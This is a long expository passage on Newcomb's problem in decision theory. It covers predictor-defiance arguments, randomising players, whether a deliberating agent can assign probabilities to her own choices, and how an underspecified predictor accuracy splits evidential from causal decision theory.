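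Let Γ be the opposite of the predictor's own answer, so that Γ(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), and ask whether Γ equals 1. Since −*Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when the predictor answers no, a correct predictor would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which no set-up can achieve. So every predictor fails on at least one task, although a different predictor may succeed on the same task. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls the proofs of such theorems almost trivial. He stresses that they hold in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and even for predictors that outperform any Turing machine or send signals faster than light.

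Takács draws the much bolder conclusion that determinism is false. She objects that Rummens and Cuypers neglect the case in which the predictor and the agent are the same, and argues that any interaction between the two turns prediction into self-prediction. She defines determinism as the possibility of calculating every event in advance, so one event that no embedded predictor can correctly announce may be enough to refute it. But earlier events could still determine what the device does. And a predictor would not become part of an agent who has no idea what the prediction is.

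### A prediction that nobody announces

Newcomb's predictor announces nothing, and the player chooses before she can look inside the opaque box. To represent this, *f* needs a third entry, *f*(silence), for what she does when she has no information about the prediction. The predictor then has to find a *q* such that

*q* = *f*(silence).

This equation always has a solution, because *q* appears only on the left. The predictor can foresee whatever the player would do without knowing the prediction.

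Suppose a player would defy any announced prediction but would take one box if she heard none. A predictor that knows all three entries of her *f* knows that she would take both boxes on hearing "one box", one box on hearing "both boxes", and one box on hearing nothing. It predicts that she will take one box, puts the million in the box and says nothing, and its prediction is right. She would have taken both boxes if it had announced that prediction, so her defiance prevents the predictor from announcing a correct prediction but does not prevent it from making one.

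*Does deliberation limit prediction?* argues that if an agent is free to choose, we cannot always predict what she will do, even if we know everything about her and she uses no random process. Askell derives this from a conflict between three assumptions, at least one of which must be false: one process always predicts correctly, another always defies the prediction it receives, and someone succeeds in feeding the first process's output into the second. People respond to the halting problem by rejecting the perfect predictor, and to the case of the time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather usually by rejecting the successful defiance. They rarely deny that the two processes could be connected, since there is often no independent reason to think they couldn't be.

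Newcomb's problem only needs the prediction to be unconnected to the player's choice in this case, not in every possible case, and the opaque box ensures this by hiding the prediction. Askell suggests that even if deliberation does limit prediction, this need not concern us much, because the failures come from predictions that affect what they predict. A hidden prediction affects how much money the player takes home, but not what she chooses.

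Scriven drew a similar lesson about God. He thought God could know what we will do only by hiding that knowledge from us or by taking away our capacity to defy it. In Newcomb's problem, keeping the box closed is enough, because a defiant player who can't see the prediction can't deliberately do the opposite.

### A player who simulates the predictor

A critic can try to restore the contradiction by letting the player work out the prediction herself. Suppose she has a copy of the predictor's program and all its data about her. She runs the program, sees the result, and does the opposite. Her act then depends on the prediction just as if someone had announced it to her.

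The predictor may be able to stop an agent from simulating it and doing the opposite if it can do more computation than she can. If it runs through her whole deliberation, including her attempt to simulate it, and she runs out of time before her simulation finishes, she doesn't learn what it predicted and so cannot use the result to do the opposite. But if the predictor has a fixed budget of a million steps and she has time for two million, she can run its program to the end and do the opposite of what it predicts, so it cannot predict her reliably. Making the prediction earlier does not help, since she only needs to repeat the calculation before she chooses.

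A defender of Newcomb's problem therefore has to rule out players who can both reproduce the prediction and act against it. Nozick's original version already does this, because his player has no access to the predictor's methods or measurements. But decision theorists who idealise the player as a perfect reasoner, able to work out every consequence of what she knows, must not also tell her everything the predictor knows about her.

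Access to the prediction is not enough, because the player also needs an unusual motive. Suppose she wants only money and finds out what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes now brings her $1,000 more, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. She does so whether the opaque box is full or empty, which puts her in the second row of the table of four players, where "both boxes" is a true announcement. To be counterpredictive, she would also have to leave the visible $1,000 behind when she finds the opaque box empty, just to prove the predictor wrong. By Scriven's test, surprising the predictor would have to be worth more to her than the $1,000.

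### A player who tosses a coin

Scriven recommended that a player who doesn't know enough to reproduce the prediction make herself hard to predict by tossing a coin. With *n* options and a good randomiser, the predictor has one chance in *n* of being right. For anyone who worries that a powerful predictor could foresee how dice will fall, Scriven suggested a quantum device. Lewis and Richardson note that randomising is independent of duplicating and defying the prediction. It makes a person only as unpredictable as the best randomiser available.

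If a player decides by tossing a fair coin that the predictor cannot foresee, the predictor is right half the time whatever it predicts. That is below 0.5005, the accuracy at which EDT begins to favour taking one box. The toss makes Nozick's stipulation that the prediction is almost certainly correct false for this player, but it does not produce a contradiction.

In a footnote to his 1969 essay, Nozick stipulates that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to randomise. If you choose by tossing a coin, the being has to foresee only the toss, not how the coin will land. With a fair coin, you then get $1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $500, when you could have had $1,000 for certain by taking both boxes.

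Without the rule in the footnote, a player could do better by randomizing than by one-boxing. Suppose the predictor filled the box whenever one-boxing was the more probable act. A player could then use a device that picks one box 51 percent of the time and both boxes otherwise. The million would always be there, and the player would collect the extra $1,000 in 49 percent of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. A player who is certain to one-box gets $1,000,000 from a perfect predictor. The rule removes the advantage of randomizing and keeps the problem a choice between two acts.

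Choosing on a whim is different from tossing a quantum coin. Leslie imagines a player who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and "often as randomly as I could", and whose choice the predictor has foreseen every time. His whims were evidently less random than they felt. If he had used a truly random device and the predictor had still matched it every time, he would need another explanation. Scriven's test for supernatural precognition, as opposed to skill at inference, is whether the predictor can foresee events that are random or depend on random events.

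### "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose"

Some philosophers think Newcomb's problem is contradictory even without an announcement or a simulation. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) argues that there is no right choice because the problem is paradoxical in the same way as the Liar, the sentence that asserts its own falsehood. He draws on Richard Jeffrey, a founder of evidential decision theory, who late in life stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey compared such problems to Escher's staircase, where climbing continuously returns you to where you started.

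Slezak's derivation has two premises:

1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Substituting the second premise into the first gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which nobody can do. The derivation is valid if the demon is always right. Slezak's demon is right only 95 percent of the time, so the second premise is false in one case out of twenty.

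The first premise is the more serious problem, because nothing in Newcomb's problem implies it. The demon foresees the player's choice and puts the million in the opaque box if she will take only that box, but leaves it empty if she will take both. Either way, she does what the demon predicted, which satisfies the second premise and violates the first. Slezak's formula instead describes a player who does the opposite of what the demon predicts, and adding her to the story produces the same contradiction as the diagonal argument.

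The first premise is probably tempting because of the largest prize, since anyone who hopes for $1,001,000 hopes to do the opposite of what the demon predicted. But she has no wish to defy a prediction that she will take both boxes, since that would leave her with nothing. The dominance argument also doesn't make her keep changing her mind. It favours taking both boxes if she thinks the million is there, and it still does if she then concludes that the box must be empty.

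Slezak also recalls Somerset Maugham's story of the servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death already expected to find him that night. The servant wants to be wherever Death does not expect him, and would go there if he knew where that was. He fits the first premise far better than anyone choosing between two boxes. His story is still consistent, because he learns of the appointment too late.

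The strongest evidence against Slezak's diagnosis is his own proposal for carrying out the experiment. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. Slezak suggests connecting the electrodes to a computer that fills the second box or leaves it empty before the subject consciously decides. Such signals may not be able to distinguish one choice from the other, but the story still describes a possible experiment, so it is not self-contradictory.

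Slezak finds related ideas in several earlier papers. Graham Priest called Newcomb's problem a rational dilemma, in which a person is rationally required to do incompatible things, and Roy Sorensen diagnosed an instability in the choice. Neither diagnosis shows that the story is impossible, since people can face conflicting requirements or keep changing their minds. Maitzen and Wilson argued that the problem contains a hidden infinite regress that nobody can understand. Slezak disagrees, because he thinks the regress is a symptom of circularity and that the Liar sentence causes trouble because we do understand it.

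### What the argument rules out

The diagonal argument rules out any case in which a predictor must be right about an agent who learns the prediction before acting and is certain to defy it. Sayan and Çağatay's infallible foretellers fail for this reason if they must tell a defiant person what they foresee. So does a predictor that must be right about a defiant player who can finish simulating it before choosing. Replacing "infallible" with "99 percent accurate" helps only if the figure is an average over many players, few of them defiant, because the predictor can then be wrong about every defiant player and still be 99 percent accurate overall.

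Making the opaque box transparent would have the same effect as announcing the prediction. A defiant player would take both boxes if she saw the million and only the empty box if she did not, so the predictor could not be right about her. A small change to the rule avoids this problem. The predictor fills the box if and only if it foresees that she would take just that box on seeing it full. It then needs to know only one entry of her *f*, and it can follow the rule with any player. The defiant player would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

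Newcomb's problem with an opaque box needs no such repair, even with an infallible predictor, as long as the predictor is infallible only about players who cannot discover its prediction. Wolpert's theorem does not rule out that predictor either. The theorem rules out a device that can answer every question about the world, including questions about its own answers, whereas Newcomb's predictor has to answer only one question, about a person who has not heard the answer.

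## A chooser who assigns odds to her own choice

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a player who is still deciding how many boxes to take has no probability for taking just one, although "about 70 percent" would sound reasonable if someone asked her. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends much the same view, and philosophers use his title as a slogan for it. The dispute matters for Newcomb's problem because decision theorists use the player's probabilities to work out what she should do. Some of their formulas appear to need an act probability, which is the probability a person gives to taking an option she is still considering.

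### What the thesis forbids

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) separates two versions of the thesis. According to the weak thesis, someone who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of zero or one. According to the strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi hold, she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis has many supporters, since a player who is already certain that she will take both boxes seems to have nothing left to decide.

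The strong thesis bars the chooser only from giving unconditional probabilities to the options she is choosing between now. Other people may put odds on her choice. She may have done so herself last week, and today she may put odds on a choice she will face next week. She may also have conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the million is there if she takes one box.

But the ban spreads to anything she thinks is correlated with her choice. Let *A* be taking one box and *M* be the million's being there. The rules of probability imply that

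P(*A*) = [P(*M*) − P(*M* | not *A*)] / [P(*M* | *A*) − P(*M* | not *A*)].

Suppose the predictor is right about 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers. If the player thinks the million is 60 percent likely to be there, her probability of taking one box has to be (0.60 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.602. So if she has no probability for her own choice, she can't have one for the million either, even though the predictor filled the box or left it empty long ago and an onlooker could put odds on its contents.

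Rabinowicz notes that Spohn and Levi both accept this consequence. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, regards it as a serious drawback. He imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he can't have any view about how likely she is to worry until he has decided.

### Offering her a bet

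The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from an old way of measuring belief. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Your betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, which on the traditional view is your probability of rain. Only the ratio matters, so you should also think $9 is a fair price for a bet that pays $20 if it rains.

A player follows causal decision theory, so she thinks taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. She is offered bets that each pay out if she takes only the opaque box.

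| Price of the bet | Payout if she takes one box | Price ÷ payout | Net gain if she wins | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $300 | 0.50 | $150 | Declines and takes both boxes |
| $1,500 | $3,000 | 0.50 | $1,500 | Buys and takes one box |
| $9,000 | $10,500 | 0.86 | $1,500 | Buys and takes one box |

She buys a bet that she will take one box whenever the net gain is more than $1,000, because she can then do so, collect her winnings and finish ahead, whether or not the million is there. The odds make no difference to her, so she turns down one bet at 0.50, accepts another at the same rate, and accepts a third at the much worse rate of 0.86. No single rate describes what she is willing to pay, so if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability of taking one box.

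That is Spohn's argument as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, with the figures changed to fit the boxes. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same result in the work of Frank Ramsey, who showed in 1926 how to measure degrees of belief by people's choices between gambles. A bet on an act you are now considering attaches a bonus to that act. Your response may show how much you want the bonus, but not how likely you thought the act was.

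Rabinowicz finds a gap in this reasoning. The player pays $9,000 for the second $1,500 gain only if she is sure that she will follow through and take one box, which requires her to be certain of her own rationality. But if she is certain of that and can work out what rationality requires, she is certain what she will do, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty. Spohn could say instead that offering a bet changes the odds it is supposed to measure. But a large enough bet on what she will do next year would also change what she does then, so this argument would rule out assigning probabilities to any of her future acts, which Levi expressly allows.

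Levi makes the bet part of the choice. Suppose the same player can buy a bet that pays $100 if she takes both boxes. She can buy or refuse the bet and take one box or both, so she has four options. She prefers both boxes anyway, so buying the bet and taking both leaves her better off than taking both without it if the price is under $100, and no worse off at $100. Her betting rate is therefore 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain that she will take both boxes, and by the weak thesis taking one box is no longer an option for her. The same would happen in every decision, so only rational options would ever be available, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has a probability for her own choice.

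Rabinowicz replies that a player can be willing to buy the bet *and* take both boxes without being willing to buy the bet. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Likewise, a player who has any doubt that she will take both boxes should not pay $100 for a bet that can return at most $100.

In his 2007 answer, Levi says there is no room for such doubts. Buying the bet and taking both boxes is by hypothesis one of her options, and she can count something as an option only if she is sure that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If the bet is instead on an act she does not control, she can assign odds to the act, but then she is not deliberating. Levi also says he never claimed that act probabilities are contradictory. She may have them, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" if she cannot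 use them to calculate expected values.

Levi's answer works against the motorist example, but his argument still depends on treating probabilities as betting rates, as he acknowledges. Hájek gives a good reason not to treat them that way. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning, so his confidence would drop sharply. That doesn't show that he has no confidence now, when nobody has offered him the bet. Rabinowicz draws the same conclusion about the player in front of the boxes.

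He also describes a wager that could, in principle, measure her act probability without disturbing it. She agrees to a price for a bet on her taking one box, and the other party then decides whether she must buy or sell the bet. Suppose the payout is $100 and her probability is 0.7. At a price of $70, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At $60, buying has an expected gain of $10 and selling an expected loss of $10, so a cautious player refuses the deal in case she has to sell. She accepts only a price of $70. The method works only if she has no idea which side she will be on, because otherwise the bet would give her a motive to take one box or to avoid doing so. It also requires her to judge the deal by its worst expected value, which is a disputed rule, and under Levi's own rule for such cases she would refuse. Experimenters are unlikely to use this method, but it shows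 how she could have an act probability without being willing to take an ordinary bet on the act.

Another of Hájek's objections to Levi fits Newcomb's problem especially well. A player can be certain that she will choose rationally and still not know what she will choose, because she has not yet worked out whether the rational choice is one box or two. Until she does, both remain serious possibilities for her. Levi could answer that an ideally rational player would see the right choice at once, but then, as Hájek says, she would not deliberate.

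### What use would the number be?

Spohn had a simpler argument, which he told Rabinowicz is what makes the thesis so plausible. A person chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". White, in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, illustrates the point with someone who is deciding whether to get up and judges that she will probably stay in bed. That can't be a reason for staying there, since she can prove the forecast wrong. If she took it as a reason for getting up, she would have to revise the forecast and would then lose the reason.

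White accepts Spohn's point, but only for the choice a person is making now. A forecast of a later choice can bear on an earlier one. If you expect to say something hurtful once you have your mother on the phone, that may well be a reason not to call. In Newcomb's problem the player has no later choice to forecast, so Spohn's point applies in full, and learning that she is 70 percent likely to take one box gives her no reason for or against doing so.

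However, a chooser may still have probabilities for her own acts even if they are useless for choosing. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, how much you would like it to rain tomorrow plays no part in your decisions if you can't affect the weather, yet nobody concludes that you have no preference about the rain. Rabinowicz adds that act probabilities may even help, because a chooser can skip thinking hard about an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose.

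Brian Skyrms gave a chooser's odds on her own acts a larger role in a 1990 model of deliberation. The player starts with odds on each of her options and calculates what each option is worth. She then raises the odds of any option that is worth more than her present mixture of options, and repeats the process until the odds settle. For a causal decision theorist in front of Newcomb's boxes, the starting odds don't affect where this ends. If she begins at 70 percent for one box, taking both is worth $700 more than her present mixture, and at 10 percent it is worth $100 more, so in either case she moves towards taking both. Spohn replied to such models, in a comment that Rabinowicz prints, that a theory of how people deliberate is entirely different from a theory of what they should choose. Even if he is right, Skyrms's model shows that a deliberator can have act probabilities without contradiction.

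### Seeing oneself as free

Many people also find the thesis attractive because deliberating requires you to regard the choice as up to you, while predicting it seems to require you to regard yourself as one more object moved by causes. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that when we deliberate about an act, whether we will do it is not "an intellectual problem", because we are not trying to discover the answer but can make it true or false.

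Hájek answers that a bystander can assign odds to your choice without denying that you are free, so it is hard to see why you couldn't do the same. You also know more than the bystander does, since you may notice yourself leaning one way before anyone else can tell, so it would be strange if only you couldn't have an opinion about what you will choose.

Replying to Hájek in *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks he overlooks what is right about the appeal to freedom. She takes an example from Berislav Marušić in which you are thinking of running a marathon and have kept about 30 percent of your past resolutions to exercise. Another runner never gives up on training but has only a 30 percent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. You can decide to keep training, but the other runner cannot decide to win the lottery. If you treat the two numbers alike, you treat something that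 is up to you as though it were not.

Vavova does not say that you have no probability of finishing. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit will probably go about it badly. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction, and she thinks it does so to the extent that the act is hard. Taking one box is easy, since the player only has to reach out her hand. Vavova's examples therefore give little reason to think that the player in Newcomb's problem has no odds for her own choice.

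Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, turns the argument from freedom against Levi. In Joyce's view, a player can't see herself as entirely free to take one box unless she believes that deciding to take it will cause her to take it. She also can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding, and these beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose nine out of ten people like her have taken one box. She can still decide to take both, and her new belief that she will take both is well founded because her decision is the evidence for it. In a later paper Joyce gave the name "evidential autonomy thesis" to the idea that a rational agent, while deliberating, may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, uses the same idea against Richard Jeffrey's doubts and concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine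 decisions.

Liu and Price claim that the evidential autonomy thesis restates Levi's thesis. Levi never denied that people form intentions. Joyce counts an intention as involving a belief about what one will do, so he treats a strengthening intention as a rising probability. Ramsey and Levi use "belief" and "probability" only for opinions based on evidence, and put intentions in a separate category. Liu and Price point out that Joyce also calls it fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". They all therefore agree that a forecast based on a person's past behaviour has no authority over her while she is making up her mind.

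Liu and Price explain the agreement by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than into your own mind. Similarly, if you are still deciding what to do and someone asks what you will do, you consider the reasons for each option. In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then immediately asks whether he expects to order toast today. The second question seems merely to repeat the first.

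Joyce and Levi probably disagree less than they appear to. But how we describe the player's leaning towards one box still matters in Newcomb's problem. If it is a probability of 0.7, she can use the rules of probability to combine it with the predictor's record and calculate how likely the million is. She can't do that if it is only a partly formed intention.

### No number, or a number set aside

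Much of the argument for the thesis supports only the weaker conclusion that the player should set aside the probability she assigns to her own choice while she is choosing, which she can do while still having such a probability.

Hájek and Rabinowicz both ask what would happen to a chooser's earlier estimate if, as the strong thesis holds, she had no probabilities for her own options while deliberating. Suppose she thought yesterday that she was 70 percent likely to take one box, and today she starts to deliberate. She has learned nothing that undermines that estimate, and she remembers how she arrived at it. Yet under the strong thesis the estimate disappears, and she gets a new one once she has decided. That breaks the usual rule that people should revise their probabilities only in response to evidence.

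Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found a new clue, and she is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75 percent confident would be misleading, but nobody can give a better figure until she comes in for tea. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Marple has found a clue and the player has not. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it. They also accept that Marple might keep the old figure in memory while she thinks, but they consider whether to call it a probability a question of terminology.

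Rabinowicz suggests that a supporter of the thesis could divide the mind in a similar way, so that the part that forms opinions has access to the estimate and the part that chooses does not. Huw Price has since proposed that act probabilities exist during deliberation but are "muted". Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, because a muted probability is still a probability.

The retreat seems justified. Spohn's point about usefulness and White's example of the bed show that the number should not influence the choice, and setting it aside is enough to ensure that. The retreat also fits what would happen if the bystander asked his question. Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that someone who interrupts our deliberation can get us to wonder what we will do, and that we then find we already had an opinion. Sobel thought that only a person defending a theory would insist that the opinion formed only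 when the question was asked.

### Newcomb's problem without act probabilities

Suppose, even so, that the strong thesis is true. Whether the theories can still handle the case depends on how they write their formulas.

| Method | Does it need an act probability? |
|---|---|
| EDT, with P(*M* given *A*) defined as P(*M* and *A*)/P(*A*) | Yes |
| EDT, with P(*M* given *A*) taken as basic | No |
| CDT, calculating what each option is worth | Yes, because a probability for the million fixes one for the act |
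| CDT, comparing the two options for every possible probability of the million | No |

Textbooks define the probability of the million given the act as a ratio with P(*A*) as the denominator, so if P(*A*) does not exist, neither does the ratio that evidential decision theory needs. Spohn noticed this problem in 1978 and suggested solving it by letting a person have conditional probabilities without first having the probabilities in the ratio. Ramsey had already thought it evident that one can believe *q* to some degree given *p* without any definite degree of belief in *p*. Hájek rejects the strong thesis but has long argued for the same view of conditional probability.

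Newcomb's problem illustrates why this is reasonable. The player knows that the predictor is right about 99 percent of one-boxers, so she can say how likely the million is if she takes one box without asking how likely she is to take it. One-boxing is still worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Someone who prefers the ratio gets the same answer from any act probability strictly between zero and one. If P(*A*) is 0.7, the ratio is 0.693/0.7, and if P(*A*) is 0.2, it is 0.198/0.2, both of which equal 0.99.

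Evidential decision theory needs the probability of each prediction given the choice, so the storyteller has to state the predictor's accuracy in that form. Levi, who had complained as early as 1975 that the problem leaves out probabilities, takes the stated figure to be the probability of each choice given the prediction. To convert one into the other, the player needs probabilities for the predictions, and these, together with the stated figure, fix the probabilities of her own acts. Levi concludes that, if his thesis is true, such predicaments are not proper decision problems. The storyteller can avoid this by saying how often the predictor is right about one-boxers and how often about two-boxers. She should not also give the probability of each choice given the prediction, because Rabinowicz shows that the two sets of figures together determine the act probability. If they are all 99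 percent, the player has to be exactly 50 percent likely to take one box.

Nozick's stipulation that the player has enormous confidence in the predictor needs similar care. If the predictor correctly predicts 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers, she can be 99 percent sure that it is right about her, whatever she does. If it correctly predicts 99 percent of one-boxers but only 90 percent of two-boxers, her overall confidence depends on how likely she is to one-box, and under the strong thesis she could not put a number on that confidence.

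Causal decision theory needs a probability that the million is in the box, but under the strong thesis the player has none. Hájek takes this as a reason to think the theory requires act probabilities, while Joyce denies that the theory forces anyone to predict her own acts. The dispute doesn't change the theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of the million, so a player without that probability can still tell which option is better, although she can't say what either is worth.

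She would have no such way out if the better option depended on the missing number. One example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man must choose between two cities, believing that Death has probably predicted his choice and is waiting for him there. The better city is the one where Death is less likely to be, but the man can't identify it without estimating where he himself is likely to go. If the strong thesis is true, he cannot use causal decision theory to calculate an answer.

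Newcomb's problem is coherent even if Spohn and Levi are right. The story doesn't require the player to assign odds to her own choice, and without them evidential decision theory still recommends one box and causal decision theory still recommends two. The strong thesis only limits how the two theories may reach those answers. The case therefore needs no change, as long as its description gives the predictor's accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both.

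## A problem statement that fits more than one game

People who present Newcomb's problem usually say only that the predictor is highly reliable. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick also says that the being has never, as far as you know, been wrong about you, but he gives no separate accuracy figures for people who took one box and people who took both. Critics who call the case incomplete object to that omission.

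### Reliable about whom?

Levi made this complaint in 1975, in *Newcomb's many problems*. You can measure the predictor's accuracy by the share of people it expected to one-box who did, or by the share of one-boxers it expected to one-box. Levi argued that a high figure on one measure does not guarantee a high figure on the other.

Suppose 10,000,000 people have played. The predictor expected only 100 of them to take one box and the rest to take both, and in each group 95 percent did what it expected.

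| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 95 | 499,995 | 500,090 |
| Took both boxes | 5 | 9,499,905 | 9,499,910 |

Of the 500,090 people who took one box, only 95 found the million, so one-boxers averaged about $190. Two-boxers averaged about $1,000.50, because five of them also found the million. A follower of EDT who knows these figures takes both boxes, as does a follower of CDT, so the case no longer separates the two theories. Yet the predictor was correct for 95 percent of all players, which most people would call highly reliable.

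The trouble comes from how rarely the predictor expects anyone to one-box. Let *r* be the share of each group that does what the predictor expected, and *q* the share of all players it expected to one-box. If you take one box, your probability of finding the million is

*rq* / [*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)].

With *r* fixed at 0.95, the averages change enormously with *q*:

| Players expected to one-box, out of 10,000,000 | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
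|---|---|---|
| 100 | $190 | $1,001 |
| 1,000 | $1,897 | $1,005 |
| 100,000 | $161,017 | $1,531 |
| 5,000,000 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

EDT switches to one-boxing when the predictor expects about 530 of the ten million to take one box. If *r* is 99 percent, just over 100 is enough.

So the gap in the wording is real, but it matters only for an unusual population of players. In the example, only 5 percent of players take one box, and the predictor is wrong about nearly all of them. Nozick's friends and students split almost evenly. If half of all players one-box, and 95 percent of those predicted to make each choice do make it, then the predictor must have predicted that half would one-box, and it is right about 95 percent of one-boxers too.

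Many people supply the predictor's accuracy for each choice without noticing. Johnson's *Newcomb's Paradox* (2025), a set of talk slides, describes the predictor as "Very accurate, say 99%". Its calculation then uses 99 percent as the probability of a correct prediction given each choice.

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) approaches the missing figure by asking how much more the predictor knows about the player than she knows about herself. In Hoang's version, the predictor uses all her data and some of its own to work out a probability that she will one-box, then puts the prize in the box with that probability. If its extra data never make its estimate differ from hers, the prize is equally likely whatever she does, and she should take both boxes.

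Suppose instead that she thinks she is 50 percent likely to one-box, and expects the extra data to move the predictor's estimate to either 90 percent or 10 percent, with equal probability. Then the million is 82 percent likely if she takes one box and 18 percent likely if she takes both. With the usual prizes, a shift of only about 1.6 percentage points either way is enough to give one-boxing the higher conditional expectation.

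EDT needs only conditional probabilities like these, but CDT needs more. Johnson quotes a 1982 case from Levi that shows the difference. Well before you choose, a demon draws one opaque box from each of two urns. In the poor urn, 10 boxes in 100 hold a million dollars, and in the rich urn, 90 in 100 do. If you take a visible $1,000, you also get the box from the poor urn, and if you leave the $1,000, you get the box from the rich one.

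With the urns, the million is 90 percent likely if you leave the $1,000 and 10 percent likely if you take it, just as it is with a predictor who is right about nine in ten one-boxers and nine in ten two-boxers. EDT values the options at $900,000 and $101,000 in both cases. CDT gives the same values with the urns, because taking the $1,000 causes you to receive a box that is less likely to contain the million. It does not give these values in Newcomb's problem, where there is only one opaque box and you get it whatever you do.

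### Who sets which probability

One explanation for the long disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers is that they fill gaps in the problem statement differently and so solve different problems. Wolpert and Benford try to prove this in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), and they published the argument in 2013 as *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*. Gregory Benford, a physicist, wrote several papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb said he would take one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

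Let *y* be your choice and *g* the prediction. The joint distribution P(*y*, *g*) gives the probability of each of the four combinations of choice and prediction. The rules of probability allow you to factor it in two ways:

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) P(*g*)

Both equations are true of any joint distribution for which the conditional probabilities exist, so they don't conflict. Wolpert and Benford get two different games by adding different assumptions about who controls which term. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist.

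| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| You set | P(*y*), how likely you are to take each option | P(*y* given *g*), which has to be the same for both predictions because you can't see *g* |
| The predictor sets | P(*g* given *y*), its accuracy | P(*g*), how likely it is to make each prediction |
| Your best strategy | Take one box for certain | Take both boxes for certain |

In Fearful's game with a perfect predictor, taking one box for certain brings you $1,000,000. In Realist's game, you can't affect the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, so the best you can do is take both boxes, for an expected payoff of $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times that probability.

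Wolpert and Benford then show that you and the predictor can't both have the freedom that these games give you. Suppose the predictor sets its accuracy at *α*, which is above one half, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. You decide to take both boxes with probability 3/4, whatever the prediction is. Your choice and the prediction are then independent, so the million is as likely when you take one box as when you take both. But the predictor's accuracy means that the million has probability *α* when you take one box and 1 − *α* when you take both. Those are equal only when *α* is one half. So your plan and the predictor's can't both be carried out unless you are certain to take one box or certain to take both.

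In a 2018 version of the paper, Wolpert and Benford call a game "over-played" if the players' strategies can jointly break the laws of probability. Their remedy is to specify which of the two games is being played. Each has one best strategy, so the paradox goes away. They add that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, because the clash arises for almost any accuracy. They are right about the clash, but accuracy still matters within Fearful's game, where one-boxing is the better strategy only if *α* is above 0.5005.

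Li and Zenker accept the diagnosis and offer a corrected version of the proof. In their diagram of the two-boxer's reasoning, no arrow connects the prediction and the choice, and each leads separately to the payoff. They set the two factorings equal and derive that P(*g* | *y*) = P(*g*) if and only if P(*y* | *g*) = P(*y*). Two-boxers hold that the choice is causally independent of the prediction, and Li and Zenker infer from this that P(*y* | *g*) = P(*y*). One-boxers hold that the prediction is accurate, so P(*g* | *y*) ≠ P(*g*). The two positions therefore contradict each other. Li and Zenker conclude that the original wording leaves out causal information, and that adding it leaves only one rational choice.

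### A common cause

The weak step is the inference from causal independence to probabilistic independence. In Nozick's example of the inherited disease, an academic career doesn't cause the disease, but the two are correlated because the same gene contributes to both. Two-boxers can say the same about the choice and the prediction. They don't have to deny that most one-boxers find the million, and they assume it when they complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

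Suppose half of all players have a brain state that inclines them to take one box, the other half have one that inclines them to take both, and 99 percent of each group act as they are inclined. The predictor scanned everyone last week and filled the boxes according to their inclinations. Of 1,000 players, 500 take one box, and 495 of them find the million. The other 500 take both, and five of them find it.

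This story fixes the joint distribution and the causal structure. The brain state influences the prediction and the choice, and the choice does not influence what is in the box. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Under CDT, a player who thinks the two brain states are equally likely gives the million a probability of one half, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The theories conflict as much as before, even though both are applied to the same reading of the problem.

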